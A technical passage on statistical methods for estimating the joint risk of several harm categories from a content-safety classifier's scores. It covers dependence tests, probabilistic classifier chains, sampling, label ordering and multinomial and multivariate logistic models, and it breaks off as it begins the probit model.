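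*Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* gives an example with two input bits and three labels: whether at least one bit is 1, whether both are, and whether exactly one is. The input determines all three labels, so they are not correlated once it is known. Separate logistic regressions still got the whole label set right in only 47% of cases, because they can only draw straight boundaries and no straight boundary separates the cases with exactly one 1 from the rest. A classifier chain in a suitable order got every case right, since the first two labels determine the third. Separate logistic regressions also got every case right once the researchers passed the bits through a nonlinear transformation.

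The same paper compares this to two people sorting photographs, one looking for beaches and the other for urban scenes. If the beach labeller does better after seeing the other's answers, that person probably isn't very good at recognising beaches. In *Classifier Chains*, a 2019 review of the method, Read, Pfahringer and colleagues likewise note that strong classifiers make many links in a chain redundant, though the effect varies greatly between datasets. A large guard model may therefore leave less dependence between harms than a small one does on the same texts. A test result applies to one classifier and one source of texts, so an operator who replaces the classifier has to repeat the test.

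Results on RabakBench suggest that even commercial guard models miss cues in ways that could lower their scores for several harms at once. Chua and colleagues translated the Singlish texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and kept the original labels. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail had an F1 score of 66.5 on the Singlish texts and 0.6 on the Tamil ones. A classifier that can't process a language will tend to score both hate and violence low, so among texts with low scores, the harms it missed will be concentrated in that language. The published F1 scores measure only whether a system flagged a text at all, so they don't show the size of this effect for any pair of categories.

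### Comparing observed and expected co-occurrence

The most direct test is to count how often two harms occur together among texts with similar scores.

1. Collect labelled texts that the classifier was not trained on, including harmless ones. The annotators must have judged each category separately.
2. Use some of these texts to recalibrate each category's scores, then set those texts aside.
3. Group the remaining texts into bins in which both scores are similar, such as 0.18 to 0.22 for hate and the same for violence.
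4. For each text in a bin, multiply its two scores. The sum of these products is the number of texts that should have both harms if the harms are independent given the scores.
5. Count the texts that do have both harms, and compare the two numbers.

If the two harms are independent, about 40 of 1,000 texts with scores near 0.20 on both should contain both harms. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 6, so chance alone would usually give a count between 28 and 52. A count of 120 would be strong evidence that the harms occur together more often than independence predicts, and a count of 10 would be strong evidence that they do so less often.

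Wide bins can make independent harms look correlated. Suppose a bin runs from 0.05 to 0.35, and 500 texts score 0.05 for both harms while another 500 score 0.35 for both. The average score is 0.20 for each harm, so multiplying the averages predicts 40 texts with both. But if the harms are independent given the scores, about 1 of the first 500 texts and 61 of the second 500 will have both, or 62 to 63 in total. Multiplying the two scores for each text and then adding the products, as in step 4, gives the right expected number even in a wide bin.

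Miscalibrated scores are a harder problem because they can make independent harms look dependent. If a bin holds 1,000 texts that score 0.20 for both hate and violence but really have a 0.30 risk of each, independence implies 90 texts with both harms. The scores predict only 40, so the difference would look like strong dependence. The separate totals for each harm reveal the error, because the bin would contain 300 hateful and 300 violent texts where the scores predict 200 of each. These totals are worth checking in every bin, since a score can be calibrated across the whole dataset and still be wrong among texts with a particular score for the other harm.

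The totals don't reveal errors that cancel out within a bin. Among 1,000 texts with scores of 0.20, half might be in English, with true risks of 0.05 for both harms, and half in a language the classifier handles poorly, with true risks of 0.35. The bin would contain 200 hateful and 200 violent texts, as predicted, but again about 63 with both. Multiplying these scores does underestimate the joint risk, but the excess would disappear if the operator recalibrated the scores for each language, which is simpler than fitting a joint model. Repeating the test by language, source and type of conversation helps find such cases.

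Few texts may have middling scores on both harms, which leaves many bins almost empty. One of the methods that Park and Read compare avoids bins altogether. It fits a logistic regression that predicts whether a text has both harms, starting from the value that multiplication gives:

logit P(both) = β₀ + logit(p₁p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two per-category risks and logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). If the harms are conditionally independent, β₀ is 0. In the running example it is 1.19, which means that the odds of having both harms are 3.3 times what multiplication implies. Adding features of the text to the equation allows the dependence to vary from text to text.

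For a quick look at many pairs of categories, *Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* mentions measuring the dependence among the classifiers' errors, which requires only one classifier per category. With an existing guard model, this means subtracting each score from the true label, coded as 0 or 1, and correlating the differences for two categories. The paper presents this method as an approximation, but it is still a better guide than the correlation between the labels themselves, because subtracting the scores removes most of the association that the scores already explain.

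### Adding the true label of another category

A second test checks whether knowing one label improves the prediction of the other. The researcher fits two models that predict violence on the same labelled texts. One uses the classifier's scores for hate and violence, and the other also uses the true hate label. The researcher then compares the models' average log-likelihood on held-out texts, which is the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the true violence label.

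In the running example, a model given only the scores assigns violence a probability of 0.20 for every text, and its average log-likelihood is −0.500. Adding the hate label changes the probability to 0.60 for hateful texts and 0.10 for the others, and raises the average to −0.395. The gain of 0.106 means that the typical probability of the correct answer is about 11% higher. If the two harms were conditionally independent, the label would add no information, and the gain on held-out texts would be around zero, or slightly negative because the extra parameter fits noise in the training data.

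Both models must include the hate score. If only the second model had information about hate, the hate label could improve the prediction of violence merely by supplying information already in the score. Both models should also be able to correct the scale of the violence score, for example by using its logit as an input to a logistic regression, so that gains from fixing poor calibration aren't attributed to the hate label.

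*Learning Interpretable Rules for Multi-label Classification* (2018) describes an earlier version of the test that adds one other label at a time and checks whether the predictions change significantly. Touw and van de Velden add all the other labels together and allow any measure of performance. They use the true labels because this shows the dependence under the best conditions and avoids choosing an order for the labels. A deployed classifier chain doesn't have the true labels, so its gain may be smaller than the one measured in this test.

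Touw and van de Velden tested their measure on simulated data with six labels, which they generated in 100 different ways. They correlated it with how much their version of a classifier chain reduced Hamming loss compared with separate classifiers. The rank correlation was 0.79, so the measure was a good guide to where the chain would help. Three measures that ignore the input did no better than chance. One of them, the share of label pairs that fail a chi-square test of independence, had a rank correlation of −0.15. This is good evidence for testing conditional dependence first, but each training set had only 200 cases, and the simulations contained no safety data. Hamming loss also measures the accuracy of individual labels, so the results don't show how well the measure predicts errors in joint risks.

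The smaller the error that matters, the more labelled texts a test needs. Park and Read simulated datasets of 1,000 cases, 500 for each of two input values, with labels that applied to 30% to 70% of cases. When the covariance at the first input value was 0.04, all three of their statistical models detected it in about 96% of trials. At 0.01, they detected it in only 14% to 17%. The running example has a covariance of 0.08, which a sample of this size would almost certainly reveal. But if a test on a few hundred texts finds no covariance, it can't rule out an error of 0.01, which is large for an operator who escalates at a joint risk of 0.02.

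The simulations also suggest caution about claims that dependence is stronger for some kinds of text than for others. When the covariance was 0.09 at both input values, the models falsely detected a difference in covariance in 11% to 27% of trials, when the rate should have been only 5%. Park and Read did not use real data because the true conditional covariance would have been unknown, so they could not have checked the estimates.

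Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Among the 91 pairs of 14 categories, four or five would appear dependent at the usual 5% significance level even if none were. A stricter significance level reduces that number but makes real dependence harder to detect. It is usually better to test only the pairs that affect a decision. An operator who escalates only violent hate would need to test just one pair, violence and hate.

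## Fitting a classifier chain and reading risks from it

If two harms stay dependent once the scores are known, the operator needs a model that estimates their joint risk directly. A classifier chain does this one category at a time. It estimates the probability of hate, then the probability of violence both for a hateful text and for one that isn't, and so on through the list. Multiplying the probabilities along one such sequence gives the probability of a complete set of labels:

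P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁),

where x is the text and yₖ is 1 if category k applies and 0 if it doesn't. This is the product rule of probability, and it holds however strongly the categories depend on one another. The multiplication rule leaves the earlier labels out of every factor.

In *Classifier Chains for Multi-label Classification* (2009), Read, Pfahringer and colleagues proposed training one classifier per label and giving each the input plus all the earlier labels. At prediction time, this greedy chain fixes each label at its more likely value and passes it to the later classifiers, so it returns a single label set. In *Bayes Optimal Multilabel Classification via Probabilistic Classifier Chains* (2010), Dembczyński, Cheng and Hüllermeier kept the training but changed the prediction. Their probabilistic classifier chain keeps each classifier's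 output as a probability and follows both values of every label, which gives a probability for each possible label set. Researchers have tested chains on music clips, satellite images, peptides and other general data, so using them for harm categories is an extrapolation.

### Training one link per category

An operator can build a chain on top of a guard model's encoder without retraining the encoder.

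1. Collect texts that the encoder was not trained on, and whose annotators judged every category separately.
2. Freeze the encoder, run it once on each text and store the resulting vector z.
3. Choose an order for the categories, such as hate, violence, harassment.
4. Train a small classifier to predict hate from z.
5. Train a second one to predict violence from z and the true hate label, a third to predict harassment from z and the true hate and violence labels, and so on.

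Each of these small classifiers is a link in the chain. The simplest kind is a logistic regression,

P(yₖ = 1 | z, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) = σ(aₖ + wₖ·z + bₖ₁y₁ + … + bₖ,ₖ₋₁yₖ₋₁),

where σ is the sigmoid function, wₖ holds the weights on the text vector, and each b is the amount that an earlier label adds to the log-odds of category k. A chain for 14 categories has 91 such label weights, one for each pair. If they are all zero, the chain is a set of separate classifiers.

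Each link trains on binary cross-entropy, as separate classifiers do. But each link also receives the earlier labels as input, so the sum of the links' losses is the negative logarithm of the joint probability. This sum can therefore distinguish the two earlier sets of 1,000 texts that separate classifiers could not, one with 120 texts that were both hateful and violent and the other with 40. The links can train in parallel because the true labels are already known.

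Labels matter more for a chain than for separate classifiers. A chain trained on data that assign each text a single main harm, like GLiGuard's, would learn that hate rules out violence. Missing labels are also harder to handle. Separate classifiers can be trained with unlabelled categories left out of the loss, as Ovalle and colleagues did for Iris Content Guard, but in a chain each label is also an input to every later link, so a text with no hate label can't train a later violence link unless someone supplies the missing label.

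Two recent projects put classifier chains on top of large networks. *SRCWDNet* (2026) describes a satellite-image classifier that reduces each image to 256 numbers, then predicts the classes one after another from those numbers and the earlier labels. In *Coarse composition suffices*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a probabilistic chain on a fixed pre-trained network to predict which kinds of pathogen a peptide acts against.

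A chain can give some probability to combinations that the category definitions rule out. Pal and colleagues had a label "antimicrobial" that applies whenever any of four specific activities does, but their chain broke that rule in 11% of predictions, compared with 35% for separate classifiers. OpenAI's "hate/threatening" is a part of "hate", so a chain could likewise give some probability to "hate/threatening" without "hate". Putting "hate" earlier in the order and setting the probability of "hate/threatening" to 0 whenever "hate" is absent prevents this. For two severity levels that exclude each other, as in RabakBench, the second level gets probability 0 whenever the first is present.

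### An example with three categories

The hate and violence example contains the first two links of a chain. The probability of hate is 0.20, and the probability of violence is 0.60 if the text is hateful and 0.10 if it isn't. Suppose a third link gives harassment a probability of 0.70 if both other harms are present, 0.50 with hate only, 0.30 with violence only and 0.05 with neither. The product rule then gives the probability of each of the eight label sets.

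| Hate | Violence | Harassment | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.70 | 0.084 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.30 | 0.036 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 | 0.040 |
| yes | no | no | 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 | 0.040 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.30 | 0.024 |
| no | yes | no | 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.70 | 0.056 |
| no | no | yes | 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.05 | 0.036 |
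| no | no | no | 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.684 |

Any other risk is a sum of rows. Harassment applies in four of them, so its per-category risk is 0.084 + 0.040 + 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.184. A well-calibrated separate classifier would give the same figure, but the two methods differ on the combined risks.

| Risk | Chain | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.124 | 0.037 |
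| Violence and harassment | 0.108 | 0.037 |
| All three harms | 0.084 | 0.0074 |
| At least one harm | 0.316 | 0.478 |

With the third category added, multiplying the scores underestimates the risk of all the harms occurring together by a factor of more than eleven, up from three. It overestimates the risk of at least one harm by 0.16, up from 0.08.

A plain logistic link could not reproduce these harassment figures exactly, because it has only one weight for hate. On the log-odds scale, hate adds 2.9 when there is no violence (raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.50) but only 1.7 when there is (from 0.30 to 0.70). Teisseyre (2016), in *Asymptotic consistency and order specification for logistic classifier chains in multi-label learning*, shows that in such cases, as the training data grow, the fitted link approaches the logistic model closest to the truth in average Kullback–Leibler divergence,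 a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. When given the true earlier labels, that model still has the right average rate for its own category and the right average rate of co-occurrence with each earlier label.

In this example, the plain link would therefore still give the right risks for harassment, harassment with hate, and harassment with violence. It would put the risk of all three harms at 0.091 instead of 0.084 and the any-harm risk at 0.323 instead of 0.316. These errors are small compared with those from multiplication, and adding an input that equals 1 only when both hate and violence are present would remove them.

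### The cost of computing a risk

Each additional category doubles the number of label sets, so 14 categories have 16,384. Dembczyński and colleagues (2010) put the practical limit for evaluating every path at about 15 labels.

Scoring all 16,384 label combinations takes only one encoder run per text. Each link computes its text term wₖ·z once, then, for each combination of earlier labels, adds the label weights and applies the sigmoid. For 14 categories this takes 16,383 link evaluations and fewer than 200,000 additions, which is far less computation than one pass through even a small encoder such as GLiGuard's.

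The chain needs much more computation if the earlier labels are fed into the large network itself. Pal and colleagues fed them in together with the peptide's features, so each of the 32 combinations of five labels needed its own pass through the network. Predictions for 16,489 peptides took 4,116 seconds, compared with 646 for separate classifiers. Even with small links, full enumeration eventually becomes impractical, because each added category doubles the number of label sets. Thirty categories would have more than a billion.

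Some risks don't need enumeration at all. The any-harm risk is 1 minus the probability that every harm is absent, and that is a single path:

P(at least one harm) = 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.316.

With 14 categories this takes 14 link evaluations. The formula has the same form as the multiplication rule's, which is 1 − 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.816, but the chain's second and third factors are the probabilities that violence and harassment are absent when the earlier harms are absent. An operator who only wants to block replies that are harmful in any way can use a full chain with almost as little computation as separate scores.

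A combination placed first in the order also needs only one path. The joint risk of hate and violence is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 whatever probability the harassment link gives, because the probabilities of harassment being present and absent add up to 1. The same is true of any other categories after violence. An operator who escalates only violent hate therefore needs to fit only two of the fourteen links.

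If the two categories are not adjacent in the chain, the calculation has to sum over every combination of labels for the categories between them. For hate and harassment, it adds the probability of both occurring with violence (0.084) to the probability of both occurring without it (0.040), which gives 0.124. The first and last of 14 categories have 12 others between them, so the sum has 2^12 = 4,096 terms.

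#### Sampling

When there are too many paths to sum, sampling can estimate the joint risk. *An Analysis of Chaining in Multi-Label Classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and Hüllermeier, 2012) proposed drawing label sets at random from the chain. In the running example, the program marks hate as present with probability 0.20, then uses the matching violence probability, 0.60 or 0.10, to draw the violence label, and continues through the remaining labels. The share of draws that contain a given combination of harms estimates its joint risk.

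On a biology dataset with 14 labels and 917 test cases, evaluating every label set took 463 seconds in total, and drawing 1,000 samples per case took 4.9 seconds. The two methods got almost the same share of labels wrong, 20.1% and 20.3% respectively. But label accuracy depends mostly on whether each label's risk is above or below 0.5, so it is a poor guide to how well sampling estimates the risk of a rare combination.

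For a combination with joint risk p, the standard error from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 samples, a risk of 0.12 has a standard error of 0.010, which may be good enough. A risk of 0.001 has a standard error as large as the risk itself, and there is a 37% chance that no sample contains the combination. Reducing the error to a tenth of that risk would take about 100,000 samples. This is about six times the number of label sets for 14 categories, so exact summation would need less computation and be more accurate.

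Likelihood weighting, a standard technique for probabilistic networks, works better than counting for rare combinations. It fixes the harms of interest as "present", samples only the others, and averages the product of the fixed harms' probabilities. To estimate the risk of hate with harassment, the program fixes both as present and draws violence with probability 0.60, its probability given hate. A draw with violence contributes 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, and a draw without it contributes 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The average approaches the exact answer, 0.124. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is about 0.0006, compared with 0.010 for counting.

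### Why a greedy chain gives no joint risk

A greedy chain uses the same trained links but follows only one path. In the running example, it marks hate as absent because 0.20 is below 0.5. It then outputs 0.10 for violence and 0.05 for harassment, and assigns no harm. That label set is right, but 0.10 and 0.05 are the risks if the earlier harms are absent. The per-category risks are 0.20 for violence and 0.184 for harassment. Multiplying the chain's three outputs gives 0.001 for all three harms together, which is even further from 0.084 than the multiplication rule's 0.0074.

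A greedy chain can also overestimate a risk. Pal and colleagues give the example of a peptide with a 0.60 chance of acting against bacteria. Its chance of acting against fungi is 0.70 if it acts against bacteria and 0.10 if it doesn't, so its overall chance of acting against fungi is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. A greedy chain labels the peptide antibacterial and gives 0.70, because it leaves out the 40% chance that the label is wrong.

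The greedy chain can fail even at choosing labels. In an earlier example, a text had a 0.40 probability of containing neither harm, 0.35 of containing both hate and violence, and 0.25 of containing hate alone. Hate has a total probability of 0.60, so the greedy chain marks it as present and can no longer reach the most probable label set, which has no harms. Given hate, violence has a probability of 0.35/0.60 = 0.58, so the chain marks that as well and returns both harms. Dembczyński and colleagues use the same three probabilities, with an extra label, to show that a greedy chain can miss the most probable label set even when all its probability estimates are exact.

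Here the loss is small, a 35% chance of being right instead of 40%. The 2012 analysis proves how large it can become. With m categories, the greedy label set can be wrong more often than the best one by up to

1/2 − 2⁻ᵐ,

which is 0.375 for three categories and almost 0.5 for 14. No order of the labels can bring this worst case down to zero. The loss disappears if the categories are conditionally independent or if one label set has a probability of at least 0.5, and these conditions probably cover most harmless texts. They are least likely to hold for uncertain texts that may contain several harms, where an operator has most use for a joint risk.

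The same analysis gives a faster way to find the most probable label set. The program keeps a list of partial label sets, always extends the most probable one, and sets aside any whose probability falls below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 2⁻ᵏ, it needs fewer than about m × 2ᵏ steps, and the probability that its answer is wrong is at most 2⁻ᵏ − 2⁻ᵐ higher than for the most probable label set. With no cut-off, it always finds the most probable label set. On the 14-label biology data, the search without a cut-off took 0.34 seconds for all the test cases, compared with the 463 seconds for evaluating every label set.

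The search is fast because it ignores improbable branches, but a joint risk may be spread over many of them. In the running example, the search returns "no harm", with probability 0.684, and can stop there. This gives an any-harm risk of 0.316, but the risk of all three harms could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.316. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial label sets at each step, has the same limitation. Either method can bound a joint risk if the program also records the total probability of the branches it drops. The joint risk is then at least the total probability of the matching paths found, and at most that total plus the dropped probability. For a rare combination, this range is useful only if the dropped probability is very small.

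### The order of the categories

The product rule gives the same joint risk in any order. If we start with harassment in the running example, the risk of harassment is 0.184, the probability of hate given harassment is 0.674, and the probability of violence given both is 0.677. Their product is again 0.084. But Read, Martino and Luengo (2012) point out in *Efficient Monte Carlo Methods for Multi-Dimensional Learning with Classifier Chains* that this equality holds for the true probabilities. A fitted chain only approximates these probabilities, and which ones it approximates depends on the order.

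Teisseyre explains why with two labels and a single input feature x. The first label has probability σ(x) and the second has probability σ(x + ay₁), so logistic links fit perfectly in that order. In the reverse order, the first link has to predict the second label from x alone, and its true probability is

σ(x) + σ(x)[σ(x + a) − σ(x)].

No logistic regression on x matches this for every x. With a = 5, for example, the log-odds rise by 2.2 between x = −4 and x = −2 but by 3.5 between x = 2 and x = 4. In a logistic regression on x, they would rise by the same amount over both intervals. More training data would not correct the misfit. A more flexible link, such as a small neural network, could fit both orders, so the choice of order would matter less.

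Fourteen categories can be ordered in about 87 billion ways, which is too many to try. Read and colleagues, in their 2019 review, describe several shortcuts. One is to put the categories that are easiest to predict first, though a label that is hard to predict may still be a useful input for others. Another is to measure the dependence between labels, which can show which ones to connect but not which should come first. A third is to search for a good order by swapping labels and keeping the changes that improve performance. Read, Martino and Luengo use a random search of this kind during training. The search takes less computation if later proposals change only the end of the chain, because the earlier links don't need retraining.

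Both *SRCWDNet* and Pal and colleagues sort the labels from most to least common. The satellite project does this so that common, easily recognised classes can inform the rare ones. For harm categories, the drawback is that the last of 14 logistic links has 13 label weights to estimate, and a rare harm in that position may have few positive examples to estimate them from. Starting the chain with the harms that together trigger an escalation is easier to justify than sorting by frequency, and their joint risk then takes little computation.

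Teisseyre's own method picks, at each step, the label for which a logistic regression has the right form. It fits a candidate link, adds inputs calculated from the link's own predictions, and checks how much the fit improves. A large improvement suggests that the logistic form is wrong. In simulations with ten labels and 4,000 cases, the method found the exact order only about 1% of the time, though a random guess would succeed less than once in a million. The chosen order still made the chain more likely to find the most probable label set. On real data, when the chain evaluated every path, the method raised the share of fully correct label sets on five of six datasets, mostly by about one percentage point or less.

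Those results concern label sets. Teisseyre did not measure errors in joint risks, but did plot the estimated probabilities of several label sets for a music dataset under two opposite orders, and they differed considerably. To compare orders for risk estimation, an operator can use the average log-likelihood of complete label sets on held-out texts, which tends to be higher when the joint probabilities are more accurate. Teisseyre found that choosing an order by log-likelihood was no better than chance at recovering the one that had generated simulated data, but an operator only needs the order to give accurate risks.

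#### Averaging over several orders

Read and colleagues dealt with the problem in 2009 by training many greedy chains, each with a random label order and a random part of the data, and combining their votes on each label. A label's share of the votes is not its probability. In the running example, a greedy chain assigns no harm in all six possible orders, because the probability of no harm is above 0.5. Every category would therefore get 0% of the votes, although the any-harm risk is 0.316.

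Dembczyński, Cheng and Hüllermeier average the complete joint distributions of several probabilistic chains. If two chains put the risk of violent hate at 0.10 and 0.14, the averaged risk is 0.12. The result is still a proper joint distribution, so the per-category, joint and any-harm risks calculated from it are consistent with one another. Dembczyński and colleagues used ten chains, which takes ten times the computation of one. Averaging reduces the effect of a bad chain order but doesn't identify a good one. In an experiment on music data reported in the 2019 review, an ensemble of greedy chains performed better than single chains with the worst orders but worse than those with the best.

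For a single pair of harms, such as hate and violence, two short chains are enough, one starting with each harm. The order should make no difference in theory, so a large gap between the joint risks they estimate means that at least one link fits badly or has too little data.

The data needed grows quickly with the number of categories. Teisseyre proves that, under several conditions, a logistic chain in the right order becomes almost certain to find the most probable label set as the training data grow. One condition is that m⁴ log m becomes small relative to the number of training examples, where m is the number of labels. This doesn't give a minimum sample size, but it suggests that doubling the number of categories could require more than sixteen times as many labelled texts. If only a few labels can be present at once, as with most harmful texts, the condition relaxes to m³ log m.

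### How errors move along the chain

Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*, study a weakness of the greedy chain. Its links train on true labels, but at prediction time they receive the earlier links' guesses. If each guess independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, the last of 14 links would receive 13 correct labels only 51% of the time. In practice, one wrong label can also make the next more likely to be wrong.

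One study trained chains in 500 random orders on three standard datasets and compared the classifier at each position with a separate classifier for the same label. On two datasets, the chain did worse from the early positions onwards, and the gap widened towards the end of the chain. On the third, it did better in the first few positions and then fell behind. In simulations with strongly dependent labels, the greedy chain's advantage over separate classifiers disappeared beyond about 15 labels.

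Full summation avoids this mismatch. It evaluates the violence link once with hate present and once with hate absent, both the kind of input the link was trained on, and weights the two results by 0.20 and 0.80. Senge and colleagues left open whether the probabilistic chain has the same problem, but the calculation shows that its errors take a different form.

Suppose the hate link gives 0.30 instead of 0.20. The joint risk of hate and violence rises from 0.12 to 0.18, and the violence risk from 0.20 to 0.25. Both increases are proportional to the error in the hate link. In a greedy chain, the same error would have no effect on later links unless it moved the score across 0.5, which would switch them all to the other branch. The error in the probability of any single path is at most the sum of the errors in its factors, according to a lemma in Teisseyre's paper, so three links that are each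 off by 0.02 can put it off by at most 0.06. This bound is much less useful for a risk of 0.01 than for a risk of 0.30, because the possible error is larger than the risk itself.

Summation also requires estimates for cases that rarely occur in the training data. For a recipe, it still uses the probability of violence given that the recipe is hateful, and the violence link was trained on few texts like that. If the hate link gives the recipe a 0.001 probability of being hateful, an error in this conditional probability can change the violence risk by at most 0.001. The joint risk of hate and violence is the product of the two probabilities, so its relative error can be large, but this is harmless when the threshold is well above 0.001.

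#### Remedies that break the joint risk

Some remedies for greedy chains do not suit probabilistic ones. Senge and colleagues propose nested stacking, which trains each link on the predicted earlier labels instead of the true ones. This makes the training inputs match those at prediction time, and it reduced the share of wrong labels on eight of eleven datasets. But a predicted label is calculated from the text, so it adds no information about the true label beyond what the text contains. In the running example, the hate link predicts "absent" for all 1,000 similar texts. A violence link trained on that prediction learns a probability of 0.20 for all of them, and multiplying the two outputs gives 0.04, the same joint risk as the multiplication rule.

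*SRCWDNet* mixes the two methods, giving each link the true label 90% of the time and the chain's own prediction otherwise. This causes a smaller error than training only on predictions. If the predictions are yes-or-no labels, 20 of the 200 hateful texts reach the violence link marked as not hateful. The link then learns a probability of violence of 0.112 instead of 0.10 for texts marked not hateful, and the any-harm risk for hate and violence is 0.29 instead of 0.28. Training only on true labels avoids this error.

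A chain can pass on probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, but this doesn't reproduce the full sum. In the running example, a logistic violence link that receives 0.20 as its hate input returns a violence risk of 0.16 instead of the correct 0.20, because it averages on the log-odds scale. Even the correct violence risk would not determine how often violence occurs together with hate. Read and colleagues cite some evidence in their review that passing on probabilities improves greedy chains, but Pal and colleagues found the opposite with their pre-trained network, which had received only 0 or 1 in the label columns during training.

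## Multinomial, multivariate logistic and other joint models

A classifier chain estimates joint risk one category at a time, so someone has to choose the order of the categories. Other models estimate the joint risk in one step. *Clinical Prediction Models to Predict the Risk of Multiple Binary Outcomes* (Martin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) describes three of them alongside the chain: multinomial logistic regression, multivariate logistic regression and a probit model. The paper's examples are medical. The formulas are the same for harm categories, but applying them to safety data is mostly an extrapolation.

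### One class for every combination

Multinomial logistic regression treats each combination of labels as a class of its own. Hate and violence give four classes: both, hate only, violence only and neither. The model computes a score for each class s from the text vector z, fixes the score for "neither" at 0, and applies a softmax:

P(s | z) = exp(aₛ + wₛ·z) / Σₜ exp(aₜ + wₜ·z),

where the sum runs over all the classes. For the text in the running example, the scores would be −1.79 for both harms and −2.20 for each harm alone. Their exponentials are 0.167, 0.111 and 0.111, and "neither" contributes 1. Dividing each by the total of 1.389 gives the familiar 0.12, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.72.

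The model gives each class its own weights, so the dependence between hate and violence can vary between texts. It can be strong in political rants and absent in film reviews, for example. The model assumes that the logarithm of the ratio between any two class probabilities is linear in z. It is a good first choice when only two or three categories matter, because standard software fits it and it doesn't require a category order.

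The full multinomial model quickly becomes too large as categories are added. With 14 categories and a text vector of 768 numbers, a common size for encoders, separate outputs need 768 weights and an intercept per category, or 10,766 parameters in total. A linear chain adds 91 label weights, for a total of 10,857. The full multinomial model has 16,383 classes besides "no harm", each with 769 parameters, or about 12.6 million in total. Few safety datasets are large enough to fit that many. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a moderation classifier for Singapore on 26,207 texts. A dataset of that size would average 1.6 texts for each of the 16,384 possible label sets.

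#### Keeping only the combinations seen in training

The usual remedy is to drop every class that never occurs in the training data. If 200 label sets occur, including "no harm", the model has 199 × 769 = 153,031 parameters. Researchers who only want the most likely label set call this method label powerset. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), which covers hate speech, lists conversion to a single multi-class problem and separate yes-or-no classifiers as the two most common transformations in that field.

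*Tree-Based Dynamic Classifier Chains* (2021) points out that the model can't predict a combination that is missing from its training data. If no training text combines self-harm with fraud, the model puts their joint risk at exactly 0, even for a text where each has a risk of 0.40. Multiplying the two risks would give 0.16. The any-harm risk is less affected, because it depends only on the probability of "no harm", and that class always has plenty of examples. Label sets that occur only two or three times are also a problem, because each still has 769 weights to estimate.

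Dembczyński and colleagues describe the variant RAKEL, which fits small powerset models to random groups of labels and counts how often each label appears in their predictions. These counts aren't joint risks, and neither are the results of a vote among greedy chains. An operator who already knows which harms matter together can do better by choosing the group deliberately. A four-class model for hate and violence has 2,307 parameters. It ignores the other twelve categories, but this doesn't bias its estimate of the joint risk of hate and violence.

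#### One dependence term per pair

Park and Read describe a smaller relative of the multinomial model, the multivariate Bernoulli model. For two labels it is

P(y₁, y₂) ∝ exp(f₁y₁ + f₂y₂ + f₁₂y₁y₂).

If all three f terms are linear functions of the text vector, this is the four-class multinomial model written differently. If f₁₂ is a constant, the number of parameters falls from 2,307 to 1,539. The exponential of f₁₂ is the odds ratio, which in the running example is (0.12 × 0.72) / (0.08 × 0.08) = 13.5, so the odds of violence are 13.5 times as high when hate is present.

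For 14 categories, one constant for each pair gives 10,857 parameters, exactly as many as the linear chain, with no order to choose. However, the model assumes that three harms interact only through their pairs. It also takes more computation to train than a chain, whose links train separately, because it has to sum over all 16,384 label sets for every training text to turn its scores into probabilities. Existing category scores can't replace f₁ and f₂, because f₁ is the log-odds of hate when violence is absent, which differs from the log-odds of hate overall.

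### Adding a correlation to the product

Multivariate logistic regression starts from the multiplication rule and corrects it. For two per-category risks p₁ and p₂,

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two labels that remains once the text is known. The model subtracts the same correction from the probability of each harm alone and adds it to the probability of neither, so the per-category risks don't change. In the running example ρ is 0.50 and the square root is 0.16, so the joint risk is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The training procedure estimates ρ together with the weights behind p₁ and p₂.

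The weakness of this model is that ρ can't take every value between −1 and 1. Substituting the upper Fréchet bound, min(p₁, p₂), for P(both) gives

ρ ≤ (min(p₁, p₂) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) proves this limit, and the matching lower one, for any two yes-or-no variables. When both risks are 0.20, the upper limit is 1. When the risk is 0.20 for hate and 0.02 for violence, it is (0.02 − 0.004) / 0.056, or about 0.29. If the operator used a correlation of 0.50 anyway, the joint risk would be 0.032, which is more than the total risk of violence. Violence without hate would then have a probability of −0.012.

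Real traffic contains many lopsided texts like this one. For risks of 0.20 and 0.001, ρ can't exceed about 0.06. If a model uses one ρ for all texts, a value small enough for the most lopsided texts underestimates the dependence in the others. A larger value produces impossible probabilities for the lopsided ones. Martin and colleagues note that this restricts how much dependence the model can handle.

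Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, avoid impossible values by limiting the result. Their formula returns the smaller of the two probabilities when ρ is too high for the pair, and the lower Fréchet bound when ρ is too low. They developed it for engineering risks such as pressure tank failure, where analysts often know a correlation only roughly. The formula also accepts a range for ρ. If an operator knows only that ρ lies between 0.3 and 0.6, two risks of 0.20 have a joint risk between 0.088 and 0.136. This is much narrower than the range of 0 to 0.20 that the scores alone allow, but the operator still can't tell whether the joint risk exceeds 0.10.

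### Correlated hidden variables

The multivariate probit model imagines a hidden number behind each label. The label applies when its number is above 0:

Zₖ = aₖ + wₖ·z + εₖ, and yₖ = 1 if Zₖ > 0.

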